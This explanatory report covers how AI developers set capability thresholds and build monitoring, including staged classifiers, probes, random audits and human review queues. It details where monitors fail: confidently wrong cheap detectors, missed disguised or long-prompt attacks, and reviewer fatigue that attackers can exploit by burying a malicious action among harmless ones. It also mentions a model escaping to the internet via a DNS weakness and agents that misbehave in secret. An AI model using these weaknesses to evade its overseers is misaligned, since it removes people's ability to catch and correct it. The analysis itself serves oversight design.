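The threshold for automated research has been particularly hard to define. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Because gains multiply, doubling the rate squares a year's gain. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate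 would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Benchmark scores reveal a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened. The word "expects" allows Anthropic to act sooner, and it did so when it declared the threshold met in its November filing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred.

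METR's evaluators read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed in July. METR's own later estimate was 1.9, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That range is wide enough that careful people could easily disagree about whether the pace had doubled.

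Anthropic had less warning than it planned for. In its roadmap, it treated automation on this scale as plausible from early 2027 and assumed that most of its safety goals would be complete by then. The target date for recording and analysing all critical development work is 1 January 2027, more than seven weeks after the company declared the threshold met. According to the July policy, earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, and one of these would have helped here.

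A forecast also makes it harder to tell which duties now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. But Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models behind the decision, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

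### OpenAI's levels and the Astra decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls its two thresholds High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. Protecting a model at the Critical level may cost OpenAI much more, because the safeguards have to cover training and research as well as customer use.

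OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model's cyberattack capability as Critical if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

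The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold that shows when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The warning level of 47 in the earlier example serves the same purpose. OpenAI's High level can similarly give warning of Critical, though a model at High already needs safeguards of its own.

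The companies don't all cover the same dangers. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.0 of its policy dropped an earlier reference to assessing them. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer think cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz understands that argument but thinks a developer has to deal with cyber risk in practice. Hacking skills that trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards would not automatically trigger any at Anthropic, which would have to decide what to do once it had such a model.

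In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI tightened security around Astra. It was still benchmarking the model but could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought and alert security staff to high-risk actions, which the staff can review and interrupt. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

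Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI had already told the US government about the planned delay.

A developer that acts on "cannot rule out" applies the safeguards until someone shows that the model is safe without them, which reverses the burden of proof. This makes sense when missing a danger would be worse than applying an unnecessary safeguard. With the invented figures above, the safeguard is worth running once the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 0.2 ÷ 4 = 5%. A developer that waited for proof would leave the model without the safeguard for the weeks or months that the tests take.

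However, if the safeguard also ties up the scarce specialists, the chance has to exceed 3.2 ÷ 4 = 80%. A developer can avoid this problem by starting with protections that need few specialists, such as monitoring, which mostly takes compute, and pausing non-compliant work, which takes little compute or specialist time. It can then delay work that only the specialists can do until it has better evidence.

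The rule works less well when tests are poor. Once models get nearly full marks on every quick test, a developer can't rule out dangerous capabilities, and all its new models trigger the strictest safeguards. The threshold no longer helps it decide where to use its limited capacity. Anthropic came close to this with its quick biology tests.

One way round this is to adopt only part of the stricter requirement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, having already promised similar reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report takes staff time but delays a release less than a full set of new safeguards might.

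### Releasing a model to a limited group

A developer that doubts its safeguards can still release a model to a small number of users. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It later announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. According to The Next Web, the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Limiting access let these organisations start repairs before the public, including any attackers, had a model as good at finding flaws.

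In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Restricting access to the original model had given Anthropic time to prepare the safer version's protections while the original was already doing useful work.

A small group of users also needs less oversight. Suppose one user in 1,000 triggers an alert each week and a reviewer spends half an hour on each alert. A team with 400 hours a week can handle 800 alerts, which is enough for 800,000 users. A release to ten million people would produce 10,000 alerts, and the team would have to ignore 92% of them. The developer can start with a group its reviewers can cover and add users as it hires more reviewers or improves the detectors. Screening the first users carefully should reduce the share who trigger alerts,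 but it also takes staff time.

Restricting access to a model protects people only if others cannot get around the restriction. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a security flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without filters to block biological misuse. Anthropic cut off their access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the model's weights. The contractors worked for Anthropic's suppliers, so checking approved customers more thoroughly would not have kept them out.

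Developers can apply similar limits to their own staff. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed giving all its employees access to one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Limiting access reduces the number of people and systems that could misuse the model or be affected by its mistakes, but the developer also learns less from ordinary use.

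Restricting a model to a chosen group benefits defenders less over time. Once another company offers a comparable model to everyone, attackers no longer need the restricted one, but a hospital or small business outside the group still can't use it to find flaws in its own systems. The developer should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify wider access, and give early access to organisations whose systems many other people depend on.

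## Checking everything cheaply and suspicious cases thoroughly

Even a small group of users can produce more text than a developer can afford to check closely. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of running it. Staged monitoring avoids most of that cost by checking everything with a cheap detector and sending only suspicious items to a more expensive one. Most traffic is harmless, so the expensive detector has little to check. But if the cheap detector clears a harmful item, the expensive one never checks it.

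### The arithmetic of two stages

If the cheap detector costs c₁ per item, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap detector escalates a share e of all items, the average cost per item is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

Suppose a thorough check uses 1 unit of resources, a light check uses 0.02, and the light check escalates 5% of items to the thorough one. The average use per item is 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.07 units, 93% less than checking everything thoroughly.

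The saving reduces recall, the share of harmful items that a detector catches. Items that the cheap detector clears never reach the expensive one, so the system's recall can't exceed the cheap detector's, even if the expensive detector is perfect. If the cheap detector catches 95% of harmful items, the expensive one catches 90%, and their errors are independent, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The expensive detector alone would catch 90%, so the developer gives up 4.5 percentage points of recall to save 93% of the cost.

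Shared blind spots do less damage here than in the layered safeguards described earlier, where any one layer could prevent the harm. A staged monitor catches a harmful item only if both detectors flag it, so the first detector does no extra damage by missing an item that the second would also have missed. With the same two detectors, the system catches 90% of harmful items if the detectors' misses overlap as much as possible and 85% if the misses don't overlap at all.

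False positives, the harmless items that a detector flags, also become rarer with each stage. If the first detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless items and the second wrongly flags 1%, and these errors are again independent, the system flags only 0.05% of harmless items. A false positive at the first stage uses some compute but doesn't stop anyone's work, so the developer can make that stage oversensitive. Suppose it lowers the threshold until the first detector catches 99% of harmful items and escalates 20% of everything. Recall rises to 89.1%, but the average compute per item triples to 0.22 units. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the change catches 3.6 more harmful items per million for 150,000 extra units of compute, or about 42,000 units each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed item could do.

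In *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on misbehaving agents, fixed text patterns that cost essentially nothing to run settle 74.2% of an agent's steps, and a language model judges the rest at $0.0003 each. Checking 1,000 steps this way costs less than 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the language model judged them all. When the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, so a developer could set a monitoring budget without knowing how often its agents will misbehave.

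### How Anthropic made its filters 40 times cheaper

Constitutional Classifiers++, the second generation of Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows where the compute savings come from in practice. Cunningham and colleagues built it in several steps and tested each version with red-teamers, who tried to get dangerous answers to eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

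The first generation had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier was not given the request, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are dangerous as a reply to a particular question. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together as the model writes. Red-teamers had found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design, and they found two in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. But a larger classifier now had to check every answer, which took 50% more compute than the old pair.

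The researchers then put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one used about a third as much compute and escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77% of this, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient large classifier accounts for a factor of three, so staging contributed a factor of about 1.8. Red-teamers found weaknesses at almost exactly the same rate as before.

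The first stage used 77% of the compute, so escalating nothing would have saved only the remaining 23%. The researchers needed a first stage that used much less compute, so they turned to a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. While a model writes, it calculates a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter open model from Google. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many.

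Training the probe was harder than running it. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and one high score is enough to raise an alarm. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a brief spike would not count. They also gave more weight in training to the places where the probe most strongly suspected harm. If zₜ is the averaged score at position t, the weight of that position is

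wₜ = exp(zₜ) ÷ (the sum of exp(z) over all positions).

A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe incurs almost no penalty for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a dangerous exchange, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more legitimate scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes and a high score from one could make up for a low score from the other.

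In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average compute use of 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the two classifiers in sequence. This 7.9-fold reduction is close to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the reduction is about 40-fold.

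| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The rebuilt first generation had a stricter threshold for refusing than the original, so its refusal rate is below the 0.38% that Anthropic first published. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, so the developer accepted extra refusals in exchange for some of the savings.

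Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate by running the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. At these rates, the probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges per million and the system flags 500, so more than 99% of users whose exchanges are escalated never notice. Anthropic says the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

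Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the first generation's rate, they would have found about four weaknesses on average, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results are therefore encouraging but not strong evidence that the final system is more robust. Experts working outside the reward programme got past the earlier two-classifier version on every question, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's automated attacker has since made such searches much faster.

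### Google's probes and monitors that adjust their effort

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is harder than detecting questions about weapons, because a criminal and a company's security team may ask for nearly the same thing. Their system clears a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. Anthropic's probe never flags an exchange for refusal by itself. Google's approach makes fewer calls to the language model, but no second check corrects the probe when it gives a harmless prompt a high score.

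When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies that Flash checked only about 2% of prompts. Most of the error bars overlap, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. The error measure also counts wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as missing an attack, so a developer more worried about attacks would choose different thresholds and might escalate far more prompts.

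Many probes worked badly on prompts unlike those in their training data. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. It averages over the whole prompt, so a small amount of harmful text in a long prompt barely changes the result. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose scores each prompt by its most suspicious stretch of ten tokens, and missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

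Even the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The 95% and 90% in the earlier example are therefore optimistic for cyberattacks, at least when attackers adapt. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work on Gemini, where they add a layer that needs little compute to its other protections.

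A monitor can also adjust its effort without calling a second model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with an ordinary linear probe and add terms for combinations of activations when the result is unclear. If zᵢ is one activation, the score is

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …,

where the third term covers pairs of activations and later terms cover groups of up to five. After each term the monitor converts the score into a probability of harm, and it stops once that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With cut-offs at 10% and 90%, for example, a prompt rated 3% would need only the linear probe, while one rated 40% would get the next term.

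This often came close to the accuracy of the full calculation while using only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. The gain in accuracy was small, though. On a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full version raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 88.0 to 88.9 for the same 27-billion-parameter Google model, although the gain reached 10 percentage points for some kinds of harm on some models. The extra terms use the same activations as the first one, so they are unlikely to help when those activations contain no sign of the danger, whereas a separate model can at least read the text again.

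### Why OpenAI's monitoring costs so much more

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring system also begins with probes, which run on every token the model produces. They pass anything worrying to a series of automated investigators that use more compute at each stage. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, about 20 times what Anthropic reports for its chat filter. With this overhead, a developer with a fixed number of chips can do only 83% as much of the monitored work (1 ÷ 1.2). According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

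OpenAI published a fuller description in October, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* summarises. After the probes, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can write and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, another layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, according to *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

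The most likely reason the monitoring uses so much compute is that much of the traffic skips the probes, which are the first stage. Reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model, so the escalated share e in the formula is 100% for this traffic. If escalating 5.5% of traffic adds about 1% to compute, as Anthropic's figures suggest, running the same classifier on everything would add about 18%, which is close to OpenAI's figure. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to skip the probes to their sensitivity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, and if they flagged 90% of an agent's work, using them first would save hardly any compute.

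Each check is also harder for OpenAI's monitor than for Anthropic's filter. The filter looks for one kind of dangerous content in one exchange, while the monitor has to detect deception, data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The same action may be fine in one task and a serious breach in another, so the reviewing model has to read enough of the history to tell, for example, whether an agent that opened a password file was following its instructions.

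An agent's work also needs checking many times. For frontier training and internal Codex use, OpenAI runs the reviewing model at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Suppose an agent produces 20 blocks of 10,000 tokens and is checked after each one. A reviewer that reads only the newest block reads 200,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads everything reads 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2.1 million. OpenAI reduces the amount of text read by showing the reviewing model recent activity and leaving the full history to the investigating agent, which runs less often.

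The frequent checks give staff a chance to step in before an agent does much damage. Diario TI reports that when a model reached the internet through a DNS weakness in September, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A check at the end of a long task would have used fewer resources but might have come hours too late.

The later stages can miss unsafe behaviour even with more compute, because they rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out signs of it. OpenAI measures a model's monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect its unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment. If monitorability falls, the reviewing model's recall will probably fall too, even though the overhead stays at 20%.

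### When the first stage is confidently wrong

Many staged monitors escalate the cases where a lightweight detector is uncertain. This works only if most of the detector's mistakes are among those cases. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found that on unfamiliar attacks most of the mistakes fell outside those cases.

Majhi and colleagues tested classifiers that look at how often words and short strings of letters appear in a prompt. These run on ordinary processors and are very cheap. On attacks from the same collections as the training data, the best of them came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned language model's F1 score for about a fifth of the cost. The researchers then trained the classifiers on four collections of attacks and tested them on five others, using 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The cheap stages cleared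 2,307 of the attacks (72.2%), which the researchers describe as confident mistakes. The new attacks used words that had hardly appeared in training. Those words added almost nothing to the score, so the classifier rated the prompts as harmless when it should have rated them as uncertain.

The researchers' pipeline sent a prompt to a stronger model if the classifier's score was within 0.15 of the midpoint, 0.5. This escalated 20.3% of the prompts and recovered 397 of the attacks the classifier had missed. The other 1,910, or 60% of all the attacks, still got through. The stronger model caught 97.5% of attacks when it checked every prompt, but the pipeline didn't send it most of them. An even better model in the second stage would therefore have caught almost no additional attacks.

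These classifiers count words, whereas probes use activations that capture more of a text's meaning, so the 72.2% does not estimate how often Anthropic's or Google's probes fail. Attacks also made up 97% of the test, which is unlike any real traffic. But Google's simple probe failed in a similar way, missing 99% of attacks in long prompts although it had worked reasonably well on short ones.

Widening the range of scores that trigger escalation helps a little. In the study by Majhi and colleagues, increasing it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint raised the pipeline's F1 score on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573 but made almost no difference on familiar ones. The wider range also sends more traffic to the expensive model and still misses the most confident mistakes.

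Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, propose escalating an item when the expensive model is likely to improve on the probe's answer, whether or not the probe is uncertain. They define the value of escalating an item as

v = P(expensive model gives the correct label) − P(probe gives the correct label),

where each P is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label. The correct label is unknown in use, so they train a second small probe to predict v from the same activations.

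In one example, the first probe confidently but wrongly rated a question about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. The question ranked 100th for uncertainty in a batch of 128 items, so a rule based on uncertainty would not have escalated it. The second probe did escalate it, and the expensive model would have given the right answer, making v about 1. In another example, the first probe correctly rated a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes with 95% confidence. The expensive model got it wrong, so v was −0.95, and escalating the report would have used compute to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

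When the researchers allowed at most 35% of items to be escalated, their rule was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than one based on uncertainty. It also ranked high-stakes items above low-stakes ones 4.0 percentage points more often. They set the threshold on separate data so that the escalated share stays within the limit with 90% confidence, which is useful to a developer with a fixed amount of compute. However, this guarantee holds only while new traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold. A new kind of attack could cause both probes to give wrong scores, so the developer also needs a check that doesn't depend on any detector's score.

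### Random checks of cleared items

OpenAI also has the reviewing model check a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still working out whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

Random checks use a lot of compute for the number of harmful items they catch directly. In the first example, the low-compute detector cleared 95% of items. Sending a random 5% of those to the high-compute detector adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.0475 to the average compute per item, raising it by 68%, from 0.07 to 0.1175. The low-compute detector misses 5% of harmful items, the random check selects 5% of those, and the high-compute detector catches 90% of the harmful items it checks. Recall therefore rises by only 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.00225, or about 0.2 percentage points.

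Random checks are much better at revealing that the cheap detector has stopped working. Suppose attackers start sending 1,000 harmful requests a day of a new kind, and the cheap detector clears 720 of them. Random checks send 36 of those 720 to the expensive detector, which catches about 32. After one day, the developer has clear evidence of the problem and examples for retraining the cheap detector. Without random checks, the developer would have seen only the 280 requests that the cheap detector escalated, and might have concluded that it was still working.

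Rare harms are much harder to find this way. If a share p of cleared items is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the expensive detector never misses. With p at 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 checks, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A developer that finds nothing harmful in 3,000 checks can be about 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared items are harmful. If its cheap detector clears ten million items a day, almost 10,000 harmful ones could still get through each day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about three million checks that find nothing. If the expensive detector catches only 90% of harmful items, the developer needs about 11% more checks in each case.

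A random check of 5% of an agent's activity has a 1 in 20 chance of including a single catastrophic act. An agent that misbehaves over a long period is easier to catch. If its harmful activity covers 20 separate segments and each has an independent 5% chance of being checked, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The low chance of checking a single catastrophic act is one reason a developer might skip the lighter first stage for its riskiest work, as OpenAI does, and check all of it thoroughly.

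A developer can get more from the same number of checks by concentrating them where the detector that screens all traffic has been tested least, such as on a new product or language. Suppose 1% of traffic comes from a new product. If 3,000 checks were spread evenly, only about 30 would fall on it, and even if those found nothing, the rate of problems there could still be almost 1 in 10. Moving half of the checks to the new product would lower that upper limit to about 1 in 500, while the limit for everything else would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

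Developers can also plant known attacks in the traffic and count how many the cheap detector escalates. This needs far fewer checks than random sampling, because every planted item is harmful. If the detector escalates all 300 planted attacks, the developer can be about 95% confident that it escalates more than 99% of attacks of that kind. But planted attacks can only test for dangers that someone has already thought of, while random checks can also find new dangers that are common enough to appear in the sample.

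## Using scarce human reviewers where they change the outcome

Automated stages can reduce the number of suspicious cases, but people still have to judge the ones that remain. A developer can start by counting how many its reviewers can handle. Suppose five reviewers each have 360 useful minutes a day and a case takes 12 minutes. The team can then handle

5 × 360 ÷ 12 = 150 cases a day.

If the monitors raise 500 alerts a day, 350 of them go unread. After five days the backlog is 1,750 alerts, and the team would need almost 12 more days to clear it even if no new ones arrived.

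Delays build up well before the team reaches 150. Alerts come in bursts, and a reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven. The simplest queue model treats the team as one very fast reviewer and assumes that arrivals and review times vary at random. The average time from an alert to a decision is then

W = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

With 120 alerts a day, W is 1/30 of a working day, or 12 minutes. With 145 alerts, it is 1/5 of a day, or 72 minutes, so 21% more alerts make the wait six times as long. With 149, it is a whole working day. A fuller model with five people working side by side gives waits of about 19 minutes for 120 alerts and 78 minutes for 145, which is nearly as steep an increase. A developer that needs quick decisions therefore has to leave some of its reviewers' time free, even though this looks wasteful in a budget.

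Agents also work at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week. Each person has 30 useful hours a week, so this requires 5.6 people, more than the team of five.

### When more review makes a system less safe

The count of 150 depends on a reviewer's last decision of the day being as careful as the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

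Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how reviewer fatigue could affect the oversight of a coding agent. The study uses 125 actions, such as installing packages, deleting files and deploying code, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer.

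If n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to 80% by the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the guard's escalation threshold. Dangerous actions run without review if the guard escalates too little, and the tired reviewer approves them if it escalates too much.

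| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, reviewing everything is always less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. But even that share (64% of 125, or 80 actions) is more than three times the capacity of the reviewer in the middle row. The guard is so bad at recognising danger in these difficult cases that even a tired reviewer is better than none. Doubling the middle-row reviewer's capacity lowers the share that gets through from 57% to 39%, slightly better than the 42% reached by choosing the best threshold.

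An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time at either escalation rate.

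Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the finding that safety peaks below full escalation follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts perfect and never recovers by resting. Two-thirds of the actions need a person's approval or should not run at all, whereas most real traffic is harmless. The labels are also open to dispute, because when Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The most relaxed rated 87 actions safe and the most cautious 45. A developer shouldn't copy the 64%, but it can measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes during a shift and use that curve in place of the assumed one.

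Some experimental evidence suggests that selective review works better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehave in secret. Sending only selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything, at the same 1% false positive rate. The experiment did not involve ordinary software review, and the gain might differ at another false positive rate.

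### Which cases should go to people

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy. It recommends human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new to the system, that reach outside the organisation, or about which the system has low confidence. A coding agent could then edit its own copy of a project freely, because staff can restore the original, but it would need approval to delete a customer database.

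A developer can see the reason for this rule by estimating what a minute of review is worth. Suppose a database change has a 2% chance of causing a permanent loss of $100,000, an ordinary edit has a 20% chance of causing a mistake that costs $500 to undo, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in both. Checking the database change takes 12 minutes and saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $1,600 on average, or $133 a minute. Checking the edit takes four minutes and saves $80 on average, or $20 a minute. The reviewer's time is worth more than six times as much on the database change, even though the edit is ten times as likely to be wrong.

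Jarmak recommends placing reviews where a person can still alter the result, because a review saves nothing once the agent has made the change. When deployment makes a change permanent, the review has to come before deployment. When an agent tends to plan more than its task requires, someone should check the plan, because correcting finished work takes a lot of effort. Some reasons for review appear only while the agent is working, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives unusual behaviour and mounting costs as examples.

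Rules that check one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. An agent might read a password, write it to a file and then publish the file, and each step could look routine. An automated monitor that reads the whole sequence can catch this and send all the steps to a person as one case.

How the system presents a case also affects capacity. Jarmak wants every alert to include what is at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system could not decide. If this cut the average review from 12 minutes to 8, the five reviewers could handle 225 cases a day instead of 150.

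Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For serious cases, a developer can hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 participants in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, which explanations had failed to do. These measures take extra time, so a developer short of reviewers should save them for decisions where a careless approval would do serious harm.

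### Evidence from medical triage

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built an AI system that sorts cases by how much expertise they need, as hospitals have long done. Language models play nurses, physicians and specialists, with up to three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. An agent can refer a case upwards, and the next tier can accept it or send it back with comments.

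When the researchers removed agents from one tier at a time, safety scores fell most without the first tier and least without the third. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest there was less safe. If these results also hold for people, a developer that has its least experienced reviewers sort cases first may be making a mistake, because whoever sorts first determines which cases the experts see.

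In a study with 20 triage scenarios, six doctors made their own decision in each case before seeing the system's assessment. Kim and colleagues report that the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, a gain of only four cases.

The system referred cases to doctors more often when its agents were confident, mainly because they had rated those cases as high or critical risk. A rule based only on uncertainty would not have referred many of these cases. This supports the advice to choose cases for human review by their stakes as well as by the system's confidence.

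The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, with a reliability score of 0.61 out of 1. They agreed much less on whether the system's final answer was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). Adding a second reviewer to a hard case may therefore produce a disagreement, so someone needs the authority to settle it. The study did not test doctors who were tired or had a long queue, so it doesn't show how many cases one person can review well.

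### Limits on each reviewer's load

Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a maximum number of reviews for each person, risk tier and period. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

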